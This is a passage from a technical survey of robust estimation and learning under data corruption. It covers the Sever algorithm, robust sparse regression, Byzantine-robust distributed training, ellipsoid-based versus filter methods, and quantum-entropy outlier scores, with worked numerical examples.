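Outliers that have distorted the model stand out at this point because the average gradient is zero. If the inliers' gradients average g at the trained parameters, the outliers' gradients must average −(1 − ε)g/ε to cancel them. With ε = 0.05, that is 19 times as long as g and in the opposite direction. The variance along g is then at least (1 − ε)‖g‖²/ε, which is 19‖g‖² in this example. If the inliers' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, and the filter stops when the variance is at most a constant times σ², then ‖g‖ is at most of order σ√ε.

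Sever's main guarantee is essentially that, with probability at least 9/10, the gradient of the true average loss at the final parameters is at most of order σ√ε, plus whatever gradient the training method leaves. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension and also holds for non-convex losses. For convex losses, a small gradient also means the loss is nearly optimal. If the permitted parameters lie within distance r of the origin, the excess loss is of order rσ√ε. If the loss also has a curvature of at least ξ in every direction, the parameters are within order σ√ε/ξ of the best ones.

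Sever is faster than filtering at every step because it filters rarely and never has to find the same outlier twice. Filtering at every step starts again from the full data each time. But Sever needs the stronger assumption that one fixed set of inliers has well-behaved gradients at every permitted w, whereas filtering at every step allows the set of good samples to vary with w.

The guarantees for specific models are weaker or need more data. For linear regression with bounded fourth moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error of order √ε using about d⁵/ε² samples. For two standard classification methods, logistic regression and support vector machines, about d/ε samples are enough, but the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithms. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, while √ε is 0.1.

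*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) proves a related result that doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. If two distributions differ by a small fraction ε and the gradients of both have bounded covariance at every parameter value w, then the parameters that minimise the average loss on one distribution have limited excess loss on the other. The paper notes that this route to robust regression is not necessarily optimal. One reason is that a covariance bound alone cannot give a gradient error below order √ε.

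### Sever on drug and spam data

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring samples in each of a fixed number of rounds. They compared it with methods that remove samples with large losses, long gradients or distant covariates, and with RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and keeps the best one.

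The first task was ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the squared loss. One dataset was synthetic, with 5,000 training samples in 500 dimensions, and the other came from drug discovery, with 3,084 in 410 dimensions. The attacker tried to make the model predict 0 for every input. In the basic form of the attack, each of m identical outliers has covariates (Σyᵢxᵢ)/(cm) and response −c, where the sum is over the clean samples and c is a constant. At w = 0, the outliers' gradients add up to Σyᵢxᵢ and the clean samples' gradients add up to −Σyᵢxᵢ, so the total is zero and training stops there. The attacker can adjust the outliers' covariates and responses until neither these values nor the losses look unusual.

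On the drug data with 10 per cent outliers, Sever had a mean squared test error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without planted outliers. Sever therefore removed much of the damage, but was only modestly better than the best alternative. It clearly outperformed the other methods once outliers exceeded about 1.5 per cent of the synthetic data or 5.5 per cent of the drug data. Most of the other methods did worse than no defence because they removed mainly inliers, which gave the outliers more influence. With very few planted outliers, every method improved on the error without planted outliers, apparently because the drug data already contained some natural outliers.

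The second task was classification with a support vector machine. On synthetic data in 500 dimensions, the test error without outliers was 5.8 per cent. Removing samples with large losses left an error above 30 per cent when only 1.5 per cent of the data were outliers. Sever's error stayed close to 5.8 per cent under the same attacks and was at most 9.05 per cent under the attacks that raised it most.

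The spam data came from Enron emails, with 4,137 training samples in 5,116 dimensions. Without outliers, the error was 3 per cent. With 1 per cent outliers, Sever's error under its worst attack was 7.34 per cent, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.43 to 20.48 per cent.

With 3 per cent outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53 per cent. The error was at most 7 per cent on 42 of the 48 attacks, but much higher on the other six. In those six, Sever could not detect some outliers in the first round because the support vector machine classified them correctly by a wide enough margin to give them zero loss, and therefore zero gradient. Once Sever removed the outliers it could detect and retrained, the model misclassified some of the remaining ones, which then received high scores, but two rounds were too few to remove them all. With three rounds, the error was at most 7.4 per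 cent on all six.

These results go well beyond what the theorems cover. At ε = 0.01, the classification guarantee needs on the order of 500,000 samples in 5,116 dimensions, over 100 times as many as the spam dataset has. The experiments were also easier because the attacker could only add samples, and because Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the penalty strength using clean data and set the number of removals from the true ε.

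### Sparse regression

Liu and colleagues apply the sparse filter to regression with fewer samples than dimensions. They assume that the clean data follow

yᵢ = xᵢ·w* + ξᵢ

where w* is k-sparse, xᵢ is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ, and ξᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The adversary can replace a fraction ε of the samples, including their covariates. Earlier polynomial-time methods based on trimming could handle this kind of corruption only for ε up to order 1/√k.

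The mean gradient over clean data is G = Σ(w − w*). If Σ is the identity and w has at most k′ non-zero coordinates, G has at most k′ + k, so a sparse mean estimator can estimate it. Liu and colleagues define a robust sparse gradient estimator as any procedure that returns an estimate Ĝ with

‖Ĝ − G‖² ≤ α‖G‖² + ψ

with high probability, where α and ψ depend on ε. This is the squared counterpart of the condition that Prasad and colleagues use.

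The estimate goes into iterative hard thresholding, a version of gradient descent for sparse problems. Starting from w = 0, each step moves w against the estimated gradient, keeps the k′ largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero:

w_(t+1) = P(w_t − ηĜ_t)

Here P is the thresholding operation and η is the step size. The theory uses a fresh batch of samples in each step, as in the algorithm of Prasad and colleagues.

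### The convergence proof

Let c now be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest, and let e_t be the distance from w_t to w*. Liu and colleagues keep k′ = c²k coordinates and set η to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The proof bounds the effect of one step:

1. A step with the exact gradient, before thresholding, multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 1/c.
2. The error in the gradient adds at most η√(α‖G‖² + ψ). Because ‖G‖ is at most the largest eigenvalue times e_t, this is at most √α e_t + η√ψ.
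3. Thresholding can increase the distance to w*, but by a factor of at most s = (1 + √(4c² + 1))/(2c). This is about 1.62 for c = 1, 1.28 for c = 2 and 1.05 for c = 10.
4. Together, these give e_(t+1) ≤ s(1 − 1/c + √α)e_t + sη√ψ.

If √α is at most 1/(2c), the factor multiplying e_t is below 1 for every c. Summing the geometric series then bounds the final error by a constant times √ψ. The procedure is therefore as accurate, up to a constant, as a single gradient estimate at w*, and it needs on the order of log(‖w*‖/√ψ) steps.

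The constant can be larger than the paper implies. Liu and colleagues state that the factor ρ is at most 1 − 1/(10c), but this doesn't follow from √α ≤ 1/(2c). For c = 2, ρ can be 0.961 instead of 0.95. For c = 10, it can be 0.9987 instead of 0.99, so the multiplier 1/(1 − ρ) can be about 760 instead of 100. The stated bound holds if √α ≤ 1/(4c). Their theorem is still correct because they treat c as a constant.

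The condition on α also limits how much corruption the method can tolerate. For the filter, α is of order ε up to logarithmic factors, so ε must be below order 1/c². With c = 10 and √α ≤ 1/(2c), the limit on ε would be 0.25 per cent if the hidden constant were 1.

### What the sparse filter achieves

If Σ is the identity, the variance of the clean gradients along a unit vector v is

‖G‖² + (v·G)² + σ²

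The gradients vary less as w approaches w*, because G shrinks, so the filter can use a lower threshold and becomes more accurate. Liu and colleagues show that its squared error is of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²), up to logarithms, with on the order of k² log d/ε samples per step. In their definition, ψ is then of order εσ², and the final error in w is of order σ√ε. The total number of samples is the number per step times T, which is of order log(‖w*‖/(σ√ε)).

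In the earlier example with d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, five steps need about 46,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. The best possible error for this problem is of order σε. Filtering does not reach it, but an ellipsoid-based gradient estimator comes close when Σ is the identity.

If there is no noise (σ = 0), w converges to w* exactly, even though a constant fraction of the data is corrupt. In the theory, though, each further digit of precision takes more steps, and each step uses a fresh batch of data.

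The filter never subtracts the covariance of the clean gradients, so it also works when Σ is unknown, provided that each row of Σ has at most r non-zero entries. The mean gradient Σ(w − w*) then has at most r(k′ + k) non-zero coordinates, so the only change is that the filter has to check a larger class of sparse directions. The error is still of order σ√ε, but the number of samples per step rises by a factor of r², to the order of r²k² log d/ε.

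### Why one mean estimate is not enough

When the covariates have identity covariance, gradient descent seems unnecessary. The mean of y·x over clean data is exactly w*, so a robust sparse mean estimator applied to the vectors yᵢxᵢ estimates w* directly.

However, these vectors vary a lot when w* is large, even if the responses contain no noise. Their variance along w* is 2‖w*‖² + σ². The filter's estimate has an error of order √ε × √(‖w*‖² + σ²), which grows with ‖w*‖. The best known estimator of this kind, which uses the ellipsoid method, has an error that scales with ε instead of √ε but still depends on ‖w*‖.

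Gradient descent avoids the problem because each step estimates the remaining error. At w = 0, the gradient of a sample is −yx, so the shortcut matches the first step of robust gradient descent, apart from thresholding. Later steps use the residuals y − w·x, which are smaller. The table shows the errors for ε = 0.01 and ‖w*‖ = 10, assuming each step has an error of exactly √ε × √(e² + σ²), where e is the previous error.

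| Step | Error with σ = 1 | Error with σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (same as using y·x) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Prasad and colleagues found the same weakness in a related method, which robustly estimates the mean of y·x and the covariance of x, then solves for w. In their simulations, where ‖w*‖ was √d, this method's error grew with d.

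### Simulations of sparse regression

Liu and colleagues simulated the full method with d = 500 and k = 5. The non-zero coordinates of w* were 1 or −1, so ‖w*‖² = 5. The outliers had random covariates of 1 and −1 and responses of −x·w*, so they exactly fitted a model with parameters −w*. The simulations reused the same data in every step instead of drawing fresh batches.

The logarithm of the error fell linearly and then levelled off, as the theory predicts, at each corruption level with σ² = 0.1 and at each noise level with ε = 0.1. With no noise, the error fell to machine precision.

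This attack also shows why repeated filtering helps. Take ε = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and a step size of 1, and ignore sampling error. At w = 0, the variance of the gradients along w* is 11.7, compared with 10.1 for clean data. The outliers account for only 21 per cent of the total score, so a filter may remove nothing. In that case, the first step leads to w = 0.8w*, where the average gradient is zero and ordinary gradient descent would stop with an error of 0.45. But the variance of the inliers' gradients has fallen to 0.5 and the outliers now account for 87 per cent of the score, so the filter can remove them easily. An adversary who placed outliers just below the filter's threshold near w* would provide a harder test.

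Liu and colleagues also ran the method without giving it the covariance, which they set to exp(−(i − j)²) for coordinates i and j. Every entry of this matrix is positive, so its rows are only approximately sparse, but at most five entries in each row exceed 0.01. The results were almost the same as with identity covariance.

### Filtering the covariates alone

For linear regression, filtering the data once before training can replace filtering the gradients repeatedly. Pensia, Jog and Loh filter the samples using only the covariates, ignoring the responses, and then apply a classical robust regression method to the remaining samples.

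One such method is Huber regression, which uses the squared loss for small prediction errors and a loss that grows linearly for large ones. The gradient of a sample is its covariate vector multiplied by the prediction error, with the error capped at h. The cap limits the effect of a wrong response, but a sample with very large covariates can still dominate the average gradient. Filtering the covariates prevents this. If the remaining covariates have a second moment of at most C in every direction, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality any ε fraction of the samples contributes at most h√(Cε) to the average gradient.

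The covariates don't change during training, so the filter only has to run once. Pensia and colleagues prove that Huber regression has nearly optimal error after this filtering, even if the clean covariates and noise are heavy-tailed. Two other classical methods, least trimmed squares and least absolute deviation, also come close to the optimum but need a further correction after the fit.

### Training with corrupted workers

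In distributed training, m worker machines hold n samples each. At each step, a central server sends out the current w, each worker returns the average gradient of its own samples, and the server combines the replies. A fraction α of the workers may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything. They may know all the data and coordinate their messages. The server can run a filter on the m messages, treating each as one data point.

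*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of combining the messages. The bounds below limit the size of the true gradient at the final parameters when clean gradients have subgaussian tails. The last column gives their values for n = m = 1,000, d = 100 and α = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of the final gradient | Example |
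|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | α√(d/n) + d/√(nm) + √d/n | 0.126 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | αd/√n + d/√(nm) | 0.258 |
| Filter | √(α/n) + √(d/(nm)) | 0.017 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | α/√n + √(d/(nm)) | 0.012 |

The filter's corruption term doesn't grow with the dimension. It shrinks with n because an honest worker's message is the average of n gradients, and the standard deviation of that average in any direction is of order 1/√n. The median can be better in low dimensions, since its corruption term is smaller than the filter's when d is below 1/α, which is 20 in this example.

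An adversary who sees the current parameters w can choose different messages at every step, so the error bound has to hold for every w at once. Yin and colleagues prove that it does by checking a fine grid of parameters and showing that the gradients change little between neighbouring grid points.

Even an accurate filter leaves some error in the gradient estimate, and corrupted workers can exploit it when the loss is not convex. Near a saddle point, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and gradient descent normally escapes along a downward direction. For example, the loss u² − v² has a saddle point at the origin, and its slope along v has size 2|v|. If the estimated gradient can be off by up to Δ, corrupted workers can reverse the apparent sign of that slope whenever |v| is below Δ/2. Gradient descent then moves back towards the saddle point as if it were a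 minimum.

When the gradient estimate is small, Yin and colleagues' algorithm, ByzantinePGD, tries to escape by moving w a random amount, large enough to leave the region the adversary controls, and then running gradient descent for a while. If w travels far enough, the algorithm treats this as an escape and continues from the new point. If several attempts fail, it stops. The test uses only the distance travelled, so the server doesn't need a robust estimate of the loss.

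The algorithm takes on the order of 1/Δ² steps to find a point where the true gradient is at most of order Δ and no direction curves downwards by more than order Δ^(2/5). With only such inexact gradients, no algorithm can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a downward curvature below √Δ/2. The gradient bound is therefore optimal up to a constant, but there is a gap between the curvature bound and the limit for any algorithm. At Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the curvature bound is 0.16 and the limit is 0.1.

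## How do filters compare with ellipsoid-based methods?

The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gave both a filter and an estimator that searches for good weights with the ellipsoid method, a general technique from convex optimisation. The robust sparse estimators of 2017 also used the ellipsoid method, and filters replaced it in later sparse estimators. Both approaches compute the same kind of score for each point, but a filter uses the scores to remove points, while the ellipsoid method uses them to narrow its search.

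### Searching for good weights

After an initial pruning by distance, an ellipsoid-based method keeps all the remaining points and looks for weights w₁, …, wₙ that give an accurate weighted mean. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are each at most 1/((1 − 2ε)n). One allowed weighting, w\*, gives equal weight to every inlier and none to the outliers. The algorithm cannot identify w\*, but if the inliers have identity covariance, any allowed weighting whose covariance is close to the identity has an accurate mean, by the certificate lemma. We call such a weighting good.

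If we knew μ, the good weightings would form a convex set, because the variance around a fixed point is linear in the weights. But μ is unknown, so no algorithm can specify this set. If we instead measure the spread around the weighted mean, the set is no longer convex, as the earlier example with groups at −3, 0 and 3 showed.

The ellipsoid method can search a convex set without a description of it. It needs only a separation oracle, a routine that either accepts a proposed weighting or returns a hyperplane with the proposal on one side and the target on the other. The search works as follows:

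1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains all the allowed weightings.
2. Ask the oracle about the weighting at its centre. If the oracle accepts, stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the ellipsoid along the hyperplane and keep the half that contains the target.
4. Enclose that half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and return to step 2.

If the centre violates one of the limits on the weights, that limit serves as the hyperplane.

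### How the oracle cuts

In the dense version, the oracle computes the weighted mean m and the direction v in which the weighted variance differs most from 1. If the difference is small, it accepts the weights. If the variance is instead 1 + λ, with λ above the threshold, the oracle fixes m and v and gives each point the score (v·(xᵢ − m))². It then returns the hyperplane of weightings whose average score is 1 + λ.

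The current weighting lies on this hyperplane, and w\* lies on the side with lower averages. Under w\*, the average score is about 1 + Δ², where 1 is the inliers' approximate variance and Δ is the distance between m and μ along v. By the certificate lemma, an error of Δ produces an excess λ of order Δ²/ε, which is much larger than Δ² when ε is small.

In the 100-dimensional example, the average score is 5.70 with equal weights and 1.25 under w\*, so w\* is well inside the half that the cut keeps. Among weightings that treat all inliers equally, the cut eliminates every one that gives the outliers more than 5 per cent of the total weight.

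With the same scores, a filter using soft down-weighting would remove all these outliers in one round, whereas the ellipsoid method has made only one cut in an n-dimensional space, where n is the number of points. Each cut replaces the current ellipsoid with the smallest one containing the remaining half, which has about e^(−1/(2n)) times the volume. For n = 10,000, halving the volume takes about 14,000 cuts. Halving the width in every direction takes n times as many, or about 140 million, so the number of cuts grows as n².

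The average score at w\* is below the cutoff by some margin, so no cut removes a small region around w\*. The ellipsoid can't become smaller than this region, so the search must eventually end with the oracle accepting a centre. Pruning matters because an extremely distant point would make the region tiny and so lengthen the search.

This oracle is weaker than a textbook one, which would have to accept every good weighting. Du, Balakrishnan and Singh (2017) point out in *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals* that it only has to accept w\* and cut correctly when a weighting is not good. It may reject other good weightings, as long as the cut keeps w\*.

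### The sparse version

Du and colleagues extended the method to sparse problems under Huber contamination. Li independently did the same under strong contamination in *Robust Sparse Estimation Tasks in High Dimensions* (2017). The four researchers then published a joint paper, *Computationally Efficient Robust Sparse Estimation in High Dimensions* (2017).

With fewer samples than dimensions, even w\* has a covariance far from the identity in some directions, so the dense oracle could never accept it. The sparse oracle checks only sparse directions, using the semidefinite relaxation of sparse PCA:

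1. Compute the weighted mean, keep its 2k largest coordinates and set the rest to zero. Call the result m.
2. Compute the weighted covariance around m and subtract the covariance that clean data would have. Call the difference E.
3. Solve the relaxation for E. Let λ\* be its optimum and H\* the matrix that attains it.
4. If λ\* is below the threshold, accept.
5. Otherwise, score each point by (x − m)ᵀH\*(x − m) and return the hyperplane of weightings with the same average score as the current one.

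For a k-sparse Gaussian mean with identity covariance, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε) with about k² log d/ε² samples. The factor k² is needed only to handle w\*. According to Du and colleagues, about k log d/ε² samples are enough to control the inliers' mean and covariance in all sparse directions under every allowed weighting. The relaxation can magnify errors in single covariance entries by a factor of k, so the extra samples are needed to ensure that it doesn't reject w\* or cut it off.

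The covariance subtracted in step 2 can be any sufficiently smooth function of the mean, because the oracle can estimate the covariance from m. For linear regression with identity covariance and noise of variance 1, the vectors yx have mean β (the true parameter vector) and covariance (‖β‖² + 1)I + ββᵀ. Du and colleagues derive similar formulas for generalised linear models, including logistic regression, and for estimating a sparse covariance matrix, so one algorithm covers all of these problems.

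### The two methods in sparse regression

Liu and colleagues estimate gradients for sparse regression with either the ellipsoid method or their own filter. The table gives the orders they state, omitting logarithms of 1/ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| | Ellipsoid method | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Final error in the parameters | σε | σ√ε |
| Samples per gradient step | k² log d/ε² | k² log d/ε |
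| Calls to the sparse PCA relaxation | d² | n |
| Covariance of the covariates | must be known (here, the identity) | may be unknown, if its rows are sparse |

The ellipsoid method needs more samples than the filter only when it targets a smaller error. Liu and colleagues note that for any target ε′ ≥ ε, it reaches an error of order σε′ with k² log d/ε′² samples per step. With ε′ = √ε, both its error and its sample size match the filter's. More data reduce the ellipsoid method's error further, while the filter's bound stays at σ√ε.

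The ellipsoid method's advantage in error is less clear once logarithmic factors are included. In Du and colleagues' theorem for linear regression, the error is of order ε log²(1/ε), apart from its dependence on ‖β‖. Ignoring constants, this is 0.21 at ε = 0.01, which is worse than √ε = 0.1, and it falls below √ε only when ε is less than about 0.0002. For a Gaussian mean, the bound is ε√log(1/ε), which is 0.021 at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for √ε. These are upper bounds, and either method may do better in practice.

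### Where the extra error comes from

The difference in error comes from the thresholds. The ellipsoid oracle subtracts the known covariance of the clean gradients and accepts only if the excess is at most of order ε(‖G‖² + σ²), where G is the true mean gradient. The filter stops when the total variance, without this subtraction, is at most a constant times ‖G‖² + σ², so the excess may be as large as the clean variance.

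An undetected excess of λ allows an error of order √(ελ) in the gradient. For example, when σ = 1, ε = 0.01, and w is close to the true parameters, so that G is close to zero, an excess of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.01, while an excess of 1 allows about 0.1.

Near the true parameters, the subtraction does not affect the scores. The clean covariance there is close to σ²I. Since the relaxation requires H to have trace 1, subtracting σ²I lowers the optimum by σ² but leaves the maximising matrix H\* unchanged. Both methods therefore measure variance in the same directions and differ only in how much excess variance they allow.

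The filter tolerates a higher average score because removing points is riskier than cutting an ellipsoid. In the earlier example with 1 per cent of outliers 3 units from μ, the overall average score is 1.08 and the inliers' average is 1.001. This gap is enough for a correct cut, which only requires w\* to have a lower average score than the current weighting. But a filter that removed points in proportion to their scores would remove about 11 inliers for every outlier.

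The √ε error comes from Liu and colleagues' removal rule, not from filters in general. Filters that score only the most extreme points reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for dense Gaussian data.

The same reasoning applies to the last row of the table. The ellipsoid algorithm would work with an unknown covariance if its oracle used the filter's constant threshold, and its error would be of order σ√ε. The oracle would only need the inliers to have a lower average score than the data as a whole, which follows from the same argument that shows the filter removes mostly outliers. Liu and colleagues write that the algorithm cannot handle an unknown covariance because the oracle then has nothing to subtract, but this applies to the oracle with the low threshold.

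### Counting the calls

Both methods spend most of their time solving the relaxation. Liu and colleagues state that the ellipsoid method solves it on the order of d² times and the filter on the order of n times. These counts imply that the filter is faster by a factor of order d²/n, but elsewhere in the paper they give the factor as order d². For d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the filter needs about n = 9,200 samples, so d²/n is about 11,000, while d² is 100 million.

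The count of d² steps is also doubtful. That is the usual count for an ellipsoid search in d dimensions, but this search is over the n weights, so the usual count is of order n². In a million dimensions, with the same k and ε, the filter's sample size n is about 13,800, so n² is about 190 million, while d² is 10¹², over 5,000 times as large.

The filter's count is also too high, since its theorem bounds the number of removals by about 1.5εn. If both methods run on the same n points, the ratio of calls is about n²/(1.5εn) = n/(1.5ε). For n = 9,200 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is about 61,000, with roughly 85 million calls for the ellipsoid method and 1,400 for the filter. The filter's advantage is therefore large, though it isn't a factor of d².

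### A false lemma and its repair

The 2017 analysis of the sparse ellipsoid method contained an error, which Liu and colleagues found and corrected. Let Δ be the error of the weighted mean on its worst k coordinates. The proof relied on two inequalities:

λ\* ≥ max |vᵀEv| ≥ Δ²/(5ε)

The maximum is over all k-sparse unit vectors v. The second inequality applies when Δ is well above the sampling error. Together, the inequalities would show that the oracle accepts only weightings with accurate means.

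The first inequality, which is Lemma 4.3 in Du and colleagues' preprint and which Liu and colleagues refer to as Lemma A.3, is false. It fails because the absolute value also counts a variance that is too small, which the relaxation does not measure. The earlier example with data points at (2.5, 0) and (0, 0) is a counterexample, since the maximum in the middle is 1 but λ\* is 0.5625.

Li's preprint instead defines the deviation as the largest absolute value of Tr(EH) over the allowed matrices, which gives the correct value of 1 in this example.

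The repair drops the absolute value and uses the largest vᵀEv. The first inequality is then true, because the relaxation allows the matrix vvᵀ for every k-sparse v. Liu and colleagues have to prove the second inequality again, by showing that outliers that shift the mean always create an excess of variance:

1. The outliers have at most about 2ε of the weight. On the k worst coordinates, the inliers explain only a small part of the error Δ, so the outliers contribute at least Δ/1.1.
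2. An average of squares is at least the square of the average. In some direction v₀ on those coordinates, the outliers therefore contribute at least Δ²/(2.5ε) to the second moment around the true mean.
3. The inliers' second moment along v₀ is close to its expected value. After allowing for sampling error and for the weight the inliers have lost, an excess of at least Δ²/(3ε) remains.
4. The oracle measures deviations from m instead of from the true mean. This reduces the excess by at most 24Δ², which leaves at least Δ²/(4ε) if ε is small enough.

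When the expected covariance depends on the mean, the oracle has to estimate it from m, and this lowers the bound to Δ²/(5ε).

With these constants, step 4 requires ε to be below 1/288, or about 0.35 per cent, which is stricter than necessary. If a and b are the errors of m and of the weighted mean along v₀, the change in the second moment is a² − 2ab = (a − b)² − b², so the loss is at most b² ≤ Δ². With this bound, the step works for ε up to 1/12.

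The 2017 error estimates therefore still hold. The oracle may accept a weighting whose variance is too small in some direction, but this is harmless because an inaccurate mean always produces too much variance in another direction.

### What remains of the trade-off for sparse data

Du and colleagues listed faster alternatives to the ellipsoid algorithm as future work. Filters have since provided them for sparse means with identity covariance. The 2019 filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which tests the largest covariance entries, matches the ellipsoid method's error for Gaussian data without solving semidefinite programs. Iakovidis and Pensia's 2026 certificate lets filters achieve an error near ε for subgaussian data as well.

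These filters don't directly improve the √ε in Liu and colleagues' regression result. A clean gradient is a product of Gaussian variables, so its tails are heavier than subgaussian, and its covariance changes with the current parameters. A filter would need an analysis that covers such data before it could replace the ellipsoid method there.

Convex programming still has the better proven guarantee for finding a sparse direction in corrupted data. The clean data are Gaussian with covariance I + ρvvᵀ for an unknown k-sparse unit vector v. Li's method searches for weights and a matrix A that best fits the weighted covariance, then uses the top eigenvector of A to estimate v. For ρ up to a constant, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε)/ρ with about k² log d/ε² samples. The 2019 filter has an error of order ε log(1/ε)/ρ, and its proof requires about k⁴ samples instead of k², which is 100 times as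 many when k = 10.

Li also considers the easier task of deciding whether such a direction exists. His algorithm finds the weights that bring the covariance as close as possible to the identity, as measured by the relaxation, and checks how much deviation remains. This takes about k² log d/ρ² samples, provided ρ is at least of order ε√log(1/ε). Fast algorithms are believed to need that many even without outliers, so corruption adds little to the number of samples required.

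### Faster methods for dense data

For dense means, the ellipsoid method is only of theoretical interest. With 10,000 points, it takes on the order of 10⁸ steps, and each step updates a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix that describes the ellipsoid, for a total of about 10¹⁶ operations. A basic filter in 100 dimensions takes on the order of nd² = 10⁸ operations even in the worst case.

In that worst case, the filter needs d rounds, and each takes about as long as reading the data. Researchers therefore looked for methods whose total running time is of order nd, the size of the dataset.

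Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge came close with a method based on packing and covering semidefinite programs, two special types that fast solvers can handle. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives that method's running time as order nd/ε⁶ and reduces this to order nd. The table compares the worst-case times for n = 10,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

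| Method | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid search (for n ≥ d) | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge | nd/ε⁶ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Basic filter | nd² | 10⁸ |
| Dong and colleagues | nd | 10⁶ |

If ε is fixed, nd/ε⁶ grows linearly with the size of the data, which was new at the time. But it is smaller than nd² only when d exceeds 1/ε⁶, which is 1 million for ε = 0.1 and 64 million for ε = 0.05.

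### Quantum-entropy scores

Dong and colleagues' method is a filter that scores points along many directions at once. It replaces the single direction v with a matrix U, which spreads a total weight of 1 over perpendicular directions. U is the positive semidefinite matrix with trace 1 that maximises

α Tr(UΣ̂) + S(U)

Here Σ̂ is the covariance of the data and S(U) = −Tr(U log U) is the quantum entropy of U, which is largest when the weight is spread evenly. The number α ≥ 0 sets the balance between favouring directions of large variance and including many directions. The solution is the matrix exponential of αΣ̂ divided by its trace, so an eigenvector of Σ̂ with variance L receives a weight proportional to e^(αL). The score of a point x is then

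τ = (x − m)ᵀU(x − m)

where m is the mean of the data. For α = 0, this is the squared distance from the mean divided by d, as in pruning. As α grows, U approaches vvᵀ for the top eigenvector v, which gives the ordinary filter's score.

Values of α between the two extremes can detect outliers that both extremes miss. In a 100-dimensional example, one group of outliers raises the variance to 6 along v₁, another raises it to 5.5 along a perpendicular direction v₂, and the variance is 1 in the other 98 directions. One outlier is 10 units from the mean along v₂ and at the mean in every other direction. An inlier scores about 1 on average for any α.

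| α | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Weight on the other 98 | Score of the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 27 |
| very large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 1, a single round can remove outliers along both v₁ and v₂.

Computing the matrix exponential exactly would take too long, so Dong and colleagues approximate it with a series and use random projections to reduce the dimension. This gives every score to within 1 per cent in time of order nd, up to logarithmic factors. The full algorithm repeats scoring and removal until the top eigenvalue is small. In some rounds it computes the scores from weights from earlier rounds, which makes it a version of the multiplicative weights method applied to directions.

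With probability at least 0.99, the corruption error is of order √ε for inliers with bounded covariance and ε√log(1/ε) for subgaussian inliers with identity covariance. The faster filter's error rates are thus no worse than those of slower filters. Concurrent work also achieved order nd time for bounded covariance, with better guarantees at high confidence, but it relied on semidefinite solvers that Dong and colleagues did not yet consider practical.

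Dong and colleagues also tested their quantum-entropy scores on outlier detection, which ranks points by how suspicious they are instead of estimating a mean. On synthetic and real datasets, they compared the scores with distances from the mean, scores along the top eigenvector, and methods that look for points with few close neighbours. The quantum-entropy scores often did better, and intermediate values of α outperformed both extremes.

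The advantage was clearest when the outliers were of several kinds and the inliers varied about equally in all directions, or could be rescaled to do so. Dong and colleagues designed the scores for this setting, and they expect simpler methods to work better when single outliers stand out by their length or their distance from neighbouring points. A straightforward implementation handled 1,024 dimensions, and a faster approximate one handled 8,192.

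## How well do filters work on real and simulated data?

On simulated Gaussian data with plenty of samples, a filter estimates the mean almost as accurately as averaging only the inliers would. Filters do much worse when samples are scarce, or when the inliers' covariance differs from the one used to set the threshold, as it often does in real data. Some remedies are simple, but others need information that users may not have.

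### Simulated means and covariances

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas and colleagues compared their filter with older estimators on Gaussian data with identity covariance. They used 100 to 400 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 samples per dimension, which keeps the sampling error near 0.03. Anderson and Phillips (2025) reused and described the outliers from this experiment in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. In half of the outliers, every coordinate is either equal to the true mean or 1 below it. In the other half, nearly every coordinate is 1 below the true mean, but the first is sometimes 11 above it. Together, the outliers shift the sample mean by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

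Diakonikolas and colleagues measured how much each estimator's error exceeded the error of the inliers' mean. This excess grew with the dimension for the plain mean, pruning by distance, the geometric median and RANSAC. The filter's excess stayed close to zero, and the 2016 method of Lai and colleagues had the next smallest. The pattern was the same for other kinds of outliers.

Fourth moments take up a lot of memory, so the covariance experiments used at most 100 dimensions and 200 samples per dimension, with ε = 0.05. In 100 dimensions that is 20,000 samples, while theory requires on the order of d²/ε², or 4 million before constants and logarithms. Even so, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues.

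In one of these tests, all the outliers sat exactly at the true mean. They make the sample covariance 5 per cent too small, so a search for excess variance would miss them. The covariance filter can detect them because it examines fourth moments. In 100 dimensions, a clean point's squared distance from the mean is about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so the outliers' squared distance of 0 is 7 standard deviations too low.

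### Changes to the theoretical algorithm

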